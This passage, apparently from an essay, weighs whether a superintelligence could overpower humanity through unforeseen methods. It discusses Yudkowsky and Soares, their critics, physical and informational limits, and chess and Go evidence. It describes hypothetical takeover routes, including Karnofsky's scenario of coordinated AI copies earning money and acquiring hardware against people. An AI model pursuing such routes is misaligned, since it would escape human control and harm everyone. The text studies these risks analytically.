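Yampolskiy states that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. Someone who has watched a chess program play a thousand games can estimate how often it opens with the king's pawn, even if they can't predict its opening in the next game. He also suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, which makes it a matter of degree. As a rule of thumb, he proposes that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. This rule fails for tic-tac-toe, where even an enormous difference would produce only trivial surprises.

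Results are often easier to predict than actions, and Yampolskiy cites several writers who make this point. Nick Bostrom, responding to Vinge's essay, expected that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing superintelligences would behave in some ways as economic theory predicts. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. In some of these, the only way to learn the exact pattern is to run the process, but a much simpler set of rules predicts the large-scale behaviour. Although cellular automata aren't minds, they show that the outline of a process can be predictable even when its details aren't.

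Yampolskiy's proof doesn't establish his conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. Engineers can sometimes guarantee a result without predicting the actions that lead to it, as when they know that a pump can't move more water than its pipe will carry. To rule out all guarantees about a superintelligence, he would also have to show that people could place no useful limit on what its actions achieve.

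### When greater ability is enough

*Belief in Intelligence* says that before trusting a friend to drive them to the airport, a passenger has to know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, is good enough at planning a route, and knows enough about the city. The list should also include fuel in the car, and a record of earlier journeys would help if the passenger has never met the driver.

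We can reliably infer that a more able agent will succeed when we know its goal, the domain is rich enough for ability to make a difference, the agent has enough resources, and people have measured how often such agents succeed. Stockfish meets all these conditions. Its goal is checkmate, its opponents can't search the whole game, it starts with as many pieces as they do, and its rating summarises the results of many games. A superintelligence acting in the world would meet some of these conditions better than others.

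Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that we would know a superintelligence's goal. They write in their book that the preferences of a mature AI would be "practically impossible to predict" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). If so, we could expect the AI to succeed without knowing what it was trying to do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that almost any goal would be bad for us, because people use resources that the AI could use and might build a rival to it. If they are right, we could predict one consequence of the AI's success without knowing its goal. But that is a claim about aims, and skill at chess doesn't support it. The difficulty doesn't arise when the task makes the goal plain, as when developers ask an AI to prove a particular theorem.

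The world as a whole is a rich domain, but the example of lead shows that a rich domain does not guarantee a method for every goal.

Resources are harder to judge, because neither side of the debate can point to a measurement that would settle it. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that "intelligence is not the same as power". An AI trying to take over would face billions of people and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents, many of which might resist, and Kraus doubts that it could develop new weapons as quickly as the book supposes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people couldn't steer the other AIs well enough to keep them on the human side. They also expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data than scientists do, and to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could speed up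 research a great deal, but thinks inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories would still be far from easy.

It also matters whether the agent is competing with someone or working on a problem. Somebody usually wins a chess game, so a player mostly needs to be better than the opponent. A medical researcher can be better than every other researcher and still not find a cure, because finding one doesn't depend on beating an opponent. A conflict between an AI and humanity would involve an opponent, as chess does, but the AI would also have to solve engineering and biology problems along the way, and being better than people at those would not ensure that it solved them.

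No superintelligence has a measured record. By definition it would think better than people, but the definition doesn't specify how much better, or how far better thinking would make up for being worse off in everything else. Chess ratings convert a difference in skill into an expected score. Nobody has a comparable scale for real-world conflicts, so even someone who knew exactly how intelligent the AI was could not convert that into its chance of winning.

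### Who has to prove what

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless apply the reasoning from chess to the world. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict what it will do and the easier it is to predict that it will reach the outcome it is steering toward. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, explains their terms in a review of the book. A *hard call* is a prediction about details that small changes could alter, such as when someone will build a superintelligence or which steps it would take. An *easy call* is a prediction about where things end up, whatever the path. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can track its molecules, and Stockfish will beat you at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an easy call that an uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat humanity.

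The examples show that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. But those predictions are easy because physicists have a well-tested theory of why ice melts, everyone has seen it happen, and Stockfish has a record of winning at chess. Someone who says the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence is also easy to predict needs a theory or record of similar quality. So far, their argument doesn't show that being better at thinking would make a superintelligence strong enough to defeat everyone else combined.

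Adler puts the burden of proof on people who say that intelligence isn't everything, or that there is a limit to how intelligent an AI can become. He asks them, "are you sure? How do you know?" He doesn't share the authors' certainty, but he argues that even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be an outlandish risk to accept if people could do anything about it. Karnofsky argues similarly on Cold Takes that if we are going to create something that could end civilisation if it tried, we should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous.

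Much of this dispute comes from assuming that a belief and a precaution need the same evidence. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% rejects the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly win, but can still favour strict precautions. Adler's question is a good reply to a developer who announces that a system is safe, but it does not support Yudkowsky and Soares's much higher confidence. "Uncertainty cuts both ways", as Kraus writes, and a doubter who admits to being unsure has not thereby agreed with them.

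Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, make a more basic objection. They accept that it would be unreasonable to demand direct evidence from a hostile superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. But they argue that predictions about such a system are credible only if they follow from a theory with evidence behind it, and that a theory that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is in practice unfalsifiable. They mainly dispute the claim that AIs will have alien goals, and most of their evidence is about how today's chatbots behave.

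The objection may be even more serious for claims about methods. If a critic shows that a proposed way for an AI to take over would fail, a defender can answer that the AI would use some other way, and can repeat this answer after each new refutation. If the claim is only that some unnamed method exists, no number of refuted examples can disprove it.

*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this way of arguing. According to the post, optimists look at one scenario or a few, find each improbable, and forget how many other ways things could go badly. The arithmetic works only if the scenarios are independent. A hundred independent scenarios with a chance of one in a thousand each give a total chance of about 10%. But if all hundred require the AI to obtain the same scarce equipment, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and listing more of them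 adds little. It is also impossible to add up the probabilities of scenarios that nobody has described.

S.K. gives a different reply in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, which reprints the essay with comments. S.K. argues that no existing model could take over or live independently of people, so their not trying is little evidence of what a more capable model would do. Similarly, a weaker system's failure to find a method doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. But if the failures of weaker systems count for little, their successes should count for less too. Anyone who makes this argument can't cite a surprising move by a chess program while dismissing all the occasions when nothing surprising happened.

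The general claim that better searchers find methods people had not listed is harder to call unfalsifiable, because it can be tested on existing systems. If it is true, strong programs should find things that experts missed in games and mathematics, where people have searched hard for centuries. If they never did, that would be evidence against the claim. There is no such test, or at least no safe one, for the claim that a superintelligence would find a way to defeat humanity.

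Barnett and colleagues think people will gain evidence gradually, because they expect a long series of intermediate systems between one that can do nothing against us and one that can easily take over. They offer Microsoft as an example of something that is hard to shut down but still can't conquer the world. People could watch the intermediate systems and correct what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every test takes place before the AI is strong enough to kill everyone, but the safety measures have to work after it is. Gradual progress would give people more practice, but only on less capable systems, and they could not check in advance whether the next system would use similar methods.

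### Winning by ordinary means

The case for taking the risk seriously may not depend on unforeseen methods. In a post on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents technologies and strategies that people couldn't. He then sets it aside and asks what would happen if AIs were only about as capable as people but very numerous.

He starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. He supposes that around 2036 someone develops a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that its makers could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. This would be over a thousand times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and roughly 5–10% of the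 world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to pay for more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their numbers might soon reach the billions.

People already do everything on this list. Workers earn wages, companies hire and invest, and governments develop weapons. An opponent with these abilities and a population comparable to ours would be dangerous even if none of its members were more inventive than a good engineer.

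Karnofsky's figures come from an older forecast of computing costs, and newer costs could change them a good deal, but a tenth of his estimate would still be tens of millions of skilled workers. The exact figures matter less than his assumption, adopted for the sake of argument, that the AIs would cooperate with one another against people. If they were divided, with many still working for their owners, their total number would be a poor guide to which side was stronger. Karnofsky answers those who expect a balance of power that it won't help if the AIs have goals unlike ours and are willing to coordinate. The number of copies doesn't settle whether they would be, which is the same question that divides Kraus from Yudkowsky and Soares.

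His argument therefore replaces a disputed premise about methods with premises about numbers and cooperation. Even if a critic showed that a superintelligence would find nothing new, that would not show that AI is safe. The argument is more encouraging for planners in one respect, since they can list the methods involved and start preparing for them. But a method can succeed even when the other side expects it, as when a large army attacks a much smaller one.

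### Estimating what is missing from a list

Statisticians have a simple way to estimate how much is missing from a list, called the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. For example, if an insurance company has sorted its records of 200 frauds by type, and 14 types have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next fraud will be of a type the company has never seen is 14 divided by 200, or 7%.

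To see why, we can take one case out of the records and treat it as the next to arrive. It would look new only if no other case of its type was left. If we do this with each of the 200 cases in turn, we get a new type 14 times, once for each type that occurred only once. The number of types seen once is therefore a measure of how much remains unseen, and a company whose records contained none would have some reason to think its list nearly complete.

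At 7%, the chance of at least one new type in the next ten frauds is about even. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 14 single cases, and a true figure of 4% or 10% would not be surprising. It also depends on how finely the company sorts its cases, because clerks who distinguish more types will find more that have occurred only once. It estimates how often new types will appear but not how much they will cost.

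A superintelligence would cause a deeper problem, because the estimate assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Removing one past fraud and treating it as the next one is reasonable only if the same kinds of people keep committing frauds in the same way. A much more able fraudster would search among possibilities that no earlier fraudster had considered. They might also study the company's list and avoid everything on it, which would push the share of new types far above 7%. But the share could also fall. If one of the common frauds still worked, an able fraudster might use it every time, just as Karnofsky's AIs would not need exotic weapons. So the 7% is neither an upper nor a lower limit once the agent changes.

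Records of an agent's past behaviour can mislead even when the agent stays the same and only its surroundings change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Two accounts of how the treatments work fit every observation so far, but they imply different success rates for the new patients. Under one account, the first treatment succeeds in 20% of cases and the second in 80%, while under the other the rates are 80% and 40%. An AI that wants the best result would choose differently depending on which account it had learned, so an observer who had seen only its past behaviour could not tell which treatment it would choose.

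Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out a choice with certainty in a new setting. They give a formula for deciding whether this is possible, which the observer can calculate from the agent's past behaviour without access to its inner workings. Loosely speaking, the formula is more likely to exclude a choice if the new conditions were already common in the records of past behaviour. But it compares decisions with one another, so the observer must already have a list of all of them.

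## Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

Some results are impossible however intelligent an agent is. Knowing such a limit lets planners rule out an outcome without listing the methods that might produce it. Chemistry, for example, rules out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Critics of the argument about unforeseen methods have proposed broader limits on what any mind could predict or learn, and on how quickly it could get things done. Each of these limits protects people only if it applies to every way of producing the result, and some apply to fewer ways than they seem to.

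### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow so quickly that they soon determine what happens. In *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how soon this happens on an idealised pinball table with three round disks near the top. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is at least 5 cm from the next, and the player wants to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

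Suppose two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the directions its surface faces at the two points they hit differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2*d*/*R* to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap *L* to the next disk, they are at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart as before. With Heninger's measurements, that is at least five times as far apart after every bounce.

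After 12 bounces, the gap has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) has become 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the centre, the other misses it.

Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Even a millionfold improvement in precision, down to the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine more. Greater intelligence adds none, because the precision of the placement limits the prediction, rather than the difficulty of the geometry.

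Heninger cites the quantum uncertainty principle to explain why nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle alone would allow much smaller errors, so the limit of 12 predictable bounces isn't exact. But even an error ten million times smaller would extend the prediction by only about ten bounces.

The weather is chaotic, but AI has recently got better at predicting it. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes a model trained on global weather data and records of past storms. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day cyclone forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, an advance that would normally take about a decade. In an outside test, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau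 and Renard found that DeepMind's method located 90% of the 2025 storms they examined better than a leading physics-based system did.

Hurricane Isaias, which struck the United States in October 2026, shows the practical value of such an improvement. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model detected a possible cyclone a week before Isaias formed. It also quotes a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center warning that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next.

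A large improvement in method therefore gained about a day. This fits Heninger's view that progress against chaos comes in small steps, but it doesn't show that forecasters have reached the limit. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that a later model in the same series made only relatively small further gains in predicting the path and strength of cyclones. But *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) reports a model whose errors in predicting the paths of 90 storms from 2023 were about half the average for its rivals. That average includes some older and weaker models, so the lead over the best rival may be much smaller.

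### Information

An agent can't learn what its observations don't contain, but people disagree about how much they do contain. The best-known dispute is over Yudkowsky's claim in *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though the theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

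The claim relies on counting bits. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. A physicist can write the equations of general relativity in a few lines, and an uncompressed webcam frame holds several million bits. By this count, three frames hold far more bits than are needed to pick out those equations.

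But the count is only an upper limit. Yudkowsky himself adds that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. In 2023, the computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that pictures of apples contain almost no information about general relativity.

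Suppose the frames show two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart. By Newton's law, the pull between them is *G* × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, where *G* is the gravitational constant. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. If nothing else acted on the apples for ten seconds, each would move just over a billionth of a metre towards the other, about the width of a dozen atoms. titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either movement.

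The webcam shows two objects falling side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The observer could explain the fall equally well by supposing that the ground pulls on everything or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To reach Newton's explanation, it would have to imagine an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in the picture.

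Physicists solved this problem by building special equipment. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects with a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. The evidence favouring general relativity over Newton's theory came from a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from photographs of starlight passing the sun during an eclipse.

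titotal then reveals a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass in the post are computer-generated, and the programs behind them contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A mind that deduced general relativity from those pictures would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims: Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would *consider* general relativity, whereas titotal mainly disputes that it could *deduce* the theory. With enough computing power, an agent could list every short set of equations, including general relativity and countless wrong theories that fit three frames just as well. To build something that works, the agent would have to know which theory to trust, and titotal is surely right that it couldn't learn this from the frames.

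Real AI systems are much better placed, as titotal accepts, because they learn from libraries that already contain Cavendish's and Einstein's results. Researchers can test how far these systems can go beyond those libraries. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI all the knowledge that existed before a historical breakthrough, and nothing later, to see whether it makes the breakthrough itself. The test would be severe, but it would still give the AI vastly more evidence than three frames of video.

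### Time and materials

Thinking faster speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If thinking takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, a rule that computer designers call Amdahl's law. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with four spent on analysis and design and six on growing cells, running trials and waiting for approval. If the thinking became a thousand times faster, the project would take six years and a day or two. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only about another day and a half.

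The six years are hard to shorten because nobody can find out in a week whether a drug causes harm after five years. A very able agent could need fewer rounds of trials, by running a thousand at once or choosing the most informative one, but each round would take as long as before. The agent could also replace some experiments with simulations if it already understood the process well enough to simulate it.

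Building a factory takes steel, concrete and electricity, which its designer has to get from the people who own them. It also takes time, because concrete needs weeks to reach full strength.

Other people's decisions also take time. A regulator or a board of directors reads at human speed, so a proposal that a machine wrote in a second may wait a month for an answer. Better arguments may not settle some disputes at all. *Playing in the dark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the Chinese Communist Party and the Vatican, which both claim the authority to appoint Catholic bishops in China. The writer can't see how a superintelligence could resolve this dispute, because it is about legitimacy.

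The example is less hopeless than it sounds. In 2018, after more than sixty years without diplomatic relations, the two sides signed a provisional agreement on appointments. Negotiators of ordinary ability took a long time to find an arrangement that both sides could accept, but they found one without settling who is in the right.

In *That Alien Message*, the people shorten the wait by having the slow creatures' laboratories supply parts for tiny machines. These machines build better ones, and after a few rounds of this the people can "begin to do things at a reasonable speed". This is the most plausible way around the limit, though it would probably do more to speed up experiments on bacteria than decisions by a parliament.

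### Fields where skill changes results little

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could win by playing "three-dimensional chess", meaning strategies too intricate for people to follow. An enormous tree of moves and replies can justify a chess program's queen sacrifice. Barak and Edelman argue that such trees are much less useful in the real world, where chaos and the unpredictability of other people lead to unexpected events.

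They expect better thinking to help most over medium-length periods. Further ahead, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that AI systems will be much better engineers than people are, but that their advantage as chief executives will be small at most. People will also have AI engineers on their side, so an AI with plans of its own would be competing against people with powerful tools.

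Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability. They cite the cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 80th percentile. Doctors had scored higher, at 1.2 standard deviations above average (about the 88th percentile), but earned a third as much as the chief executives.

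This is weak evidence about a superintelligence. Boards choose executives for many reasons besides ability, and the range of human intelligence is narrow compared with the gap the argument assumes between humans and a superintelligence. Similarly, a study might find that the cleverest child in a group of five-year-olds rarely leads it, but that would be a poor guide to how an adult would do in the same group.

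Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, pointing out that intelligence is of limited help in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. In Hinton's example, an adult controls a similar child by offering candy. Both examples are believable, and the main difference is that Hinton's adult has something to trade.

A reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one intricate strategy to work, so the essay would have to show that every such strategy fails. The objection is logically correct, but the AI would also have to identify the working strategy before trying it, which requires the kind of long-range prediction that chaos makes difficult.

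Even where skill exists, luck can hide it. *Playing in the dark* puts a strong poker professional's edge over a merely competent player at about 5% of the money wagered, and estimates that luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly a hundred thousand hands. The post gives no source for these figures, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because expected winnings grow in proportion to the number of bets, while the typical swing from luck grows only with the square root of that number. Someone who wins 51% of even £1 bets can expect to be £2 ahead after 100 bets, with a typical swing of £10 either way, so they will often be behind. After 10,000 bets, the expected gain is £200 and the typical swing £100, so they will very probably be ahead.

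According to the post, humanity gets only one hand to play. An AI that tried to seize power might also get only one, and a small edge would then do little for it. The same edge would help an AI far more if it made ten thousand small trades, because the gains would add up.

In the review *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala takes a middle position. He compares fields where human experts become good at their work, such as weather forecasting and chess, with fields where they mostly don't, such as stockbroking and clinical psychology. Experts need a field with stable connections between what they can observe and what follows, and they need quick, clear feedback on their mistakes.

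Long-range political forecasting offers neither. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, think such forecasting is impossible. They ask how anyone could have predicted the 20th century when the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao might have been female.

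Over shorter periods, some people forecast much better than others. Tetlock later ran a forecasting project whose best participants, the "superforecasters", outperformed intelligence analysts who had classified data. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' predictions 100 days ahead. The project used Brier scores, which add up the squared errors in the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5. The superforecasters scored 0.25 after one year, compared with 0.37 for the others, and had reached 0.07 by the end of the second. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a probability of about 81% would score 0.07.

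Sotala concludes that prediction has real limits but that people may be far from reaching them, leaving plenty of room for an AI to do better. The superforecasters are good evidence for this, since most had no special knowledge of the subjects and improved largely through careful habits of thought. But the evidence covers questions that resolve within about a year, so it doesn't show that a person or a machine could forecast politics decades ahead.

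### Ways round a limit

An agent can often steer a system it can't predict. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers, so they rarely have to predict how it would bounce off the disks.

A player who could nudge the ball could control it even among the disks. An error grows 125-fold in three bounces, so if the player measured the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, they would be off by little more than a millimetre after the third. Correcting the ball's path and measuring again every three bounces would keep the error small. With a good camera, the player could keep the ball in play far beyond 12 bounces without needing atomic precision.

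Steering requires access, however. The player has to see the ball and touch it every few bounces, and other people may notice and interfere. Forecasters can see a hurricane but cannot push it. Officials can still act sensibly, because DeepMind's model produces 1,000 possible versions of each storm, and they can evacuate a stretch of coast that many of those versions hit. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point about poker and warfare, where nobody can be sure of the result but the best moves reliably improve the odds.

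Chaos prevents an AI from carrying out an intricate ten-year scheme, but it also makes it harder for the AI's makers to foresee what it might do instead. An agent that corrects its course as it goes has no complete plan for anyone to review beforehand, and may not know its own later steps.

A limit on one method may not apply to another, and weather forecasting is an example. Meteorologists long doubted that anyone could forecast well by learning from past weather alone, and one estimate was that this would take about 10³⁰ years of data. Current AI models forecast well after training on about forty years. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this success to an apparent defect in the training data, which leave out the small, fast movements of the air where errors grow quickest. The models learn how those movements usually affect the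 larger weather without tracking them.

In one test, researchers ran versions of the same AI weather model that advance the forecast by different amounts at each step. The version that moved a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moved an hour at a time, and so included more of the fast changes, did so for only 2.0 days. But such models don't reproduce the true butterfly effect, in which the smallest disturbances grow fastest, and they can fail on extremes that have no precedent in the data.

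Even the two-week limit on detailed weather forecasts is less secure than it seemed. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of an AI weather model until its forecasts for 2020 matched what had happened. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and some skill lasted beyond 30 days. But they needed to know the later weather to make the adjustments, and when they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by only 21%. Some of the gain therefore came from compensating for the first model's faults. It is still unknown whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time for a real forecast.

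The estimate of 10³⁰ years failed because it assumed a particular way of using the data. Heninger's calculation is much more robust because it applies to any method of predicting the ball's path from a measurement of its starting position. But it limits only prediction, and a player can get a high score without predicting those bounces. Similarly, titotal's calculation rules out learning general relativity from three frames of video, but an AI could still learn the theory from a textbook.

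People are also poor judges of what is impossible. The LessWrong post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* illustrates this with things people have already done. Trevor Rainbolt, who plays a game of guessing where photographs were taken, identified Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire spent twenty minutes in a helicopter, then drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet with the right number of windows. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss talked two armed bank robbers into surrendering by phone.

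Readers of the post doubted that intelligence explains these feats. One pointed out that the Rainbolt video shows only his best guesses and that he credits deliberate practice. Another suggested that robbers surrounded by police are often better off surrendering, so the negotiator may only have needed to make them see that. These objections weaken the post as evidence about intelligence, but it still shows that readers' sense of what is impossible is unreliable. Rainbolt identified the country from a picture of blue sky that most people would have thought contained no clue, though he could do so only because he had already studied a great many other pictures.

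## Tests in chess and Go

Chess and Go remove most of the obstacles that would slow a superintelligence in the real world. The games involve no chance, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise millions of games without needing permission. Programs have been better than every human player for years, so researchers can compare predictions about a superior opponent with what happened in actual games.

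### Predicting results and predicting moves

Players of both games use Elo ratings, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts how they will score against each other. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, that player's expected score per game is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

Equal players can each expect half a point per game. With a gap of 800 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. The weaker player can expect roughly one point from a hundred games.

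The best Go programs are even further ahead of people. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game, a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has passed 3,900. For a gap of 1,285 points, the formula predicts that the human would win about one game in 1,600. The program would win almost every game, but the exact figure is an extrapolation, because AlphaGo Zero could only get such a rating by playing other programs, and weaker players tend to do slightly better than the formula predicts.

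Predicting the stronger player's moves is much harder than predicting the result. If a spectator guesses each move correctly half the time, and each guess is independent of the others, the chance of getting 40 in a row is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. Real guesses aren't independent, since some games are full of obvious recaptures and others aren't, so the true chance would be higher, but still tiny. The same spectator can be 99% sure of the result, which makes this a numerical example of Vingean uncertainty.

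The best models for predicting human players' chess moves are right about half the time. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a model called Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess, a free chess site. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model could memorise, and moves that players made with little time left. Maia-3 predicted the human's move 57.1% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models of 2020. Making the new model about sixteen times larger added only 1.7 percentage points.

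A newer study, *Otter* (2026), reached 55.23% on games with somewhat more thinking time. A version given only the current position reached 47.61%, so knowing the earlier moves helps. Knowing who is playing may help less. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) started with a model of players rated above 2000 and trained it further on individual players' games, which raised its average accuracy by 0.5%. According to *Matilda* (2026), earlier researchers gained four or five points this way but needed at least 5,000 games from each player.

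All these models predict people. The closest thing to a measured rate for predicting a superhuman program comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which compared millions of moves by professional Go players with the choices of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any professional. About 40% matched, so professionals who guessed that KataGo would choose the same move as them would be right about that often. Those who had studied the program could probably do better.

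These rates are evidence against treating unpredictability as a sign of superior intelligence. The best model fails to predict 43% of the moves in fast games between ordinary people, most of whom are not very good at chess. People often choose arbitrarily between several reasonable moves, and sometimes they blunder.

### Move 37 and move 78

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Professionals had learned to avoid this because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. The move astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo won the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo had calculated a 1 in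 10,000 chance that a human would make the same move.

Before move 37, at least 325 of the 361 points on the Go board were empty, so a player choosing at random would have picked AlphaGo's move about once in 325 tries. AlphaGo estimated that a human player would choose it about once in 10,000, or roughly thirty times less often. By that estimate, experts' training steered them away from the move, and they had not simply overlooked it. However, nobody has tested the estimate by giving the position to a large number of professionals.

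Move 37 was legal, so anyone could have listed it, and as a single move it was only an unpredicted choice. The plan behind it was closer to an unlisted method, because players had stopped considering plans of that kind. Professionals who studied the game afterwards could see the purpose of the move, and many came to admire it.

Lee played a surprising move of his own two games later. He had lost the first three games and was behind in the fourth when, at move 78, he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. DeepMind said AlphaGo had again put the chance of a human playing there at about 1 in 10,000. The program replied badly, played several more poor moves and lost, giving Lee his only win of the match.

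Later analysis suggested that AlphaGo could have kept its lead with the right replies. If so, move 78 worked because AlphaGo answered it badly, not because it would have won against any defence. Lee lost the match 4–1, but his one win shows that a weaker player can find a move that a stronger one has almost ruled out.

Deep Blue's ability surprised Garry Kasparov in the second game of their 1997 match. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe how the computer gradually built up a better position and then gave him no chance to fight back. Kasparov knew this way of playing very well but didn't believe that a computer could do it, and he accused IBM's team of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly twenty years.

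Gobet and Sala also quote Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, who lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat him wasn't especially close to perfect play either, since AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 a few months later, a gap of about 360 points by the Elo formula. People had played Go for thousands of years, yet one program became far better than they were, and another then became far better than that program.

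### Whether people could learn the new ideas

Researchers have tested in both games whether a program's new ideas are unrecognisable or whether people can learn them.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, worked with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had examined and rejected. They then looked for a set of weights *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

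*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step. Here *z*⁺ is the network's list of numbers along the preferred sequence, and *z*⁻ is the list along a rejected one. Multiplying the numbers by the weights and adding up gives a score, so *v* picks out something that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They called each such *v* a concept, whether or not anyone had a name for it.

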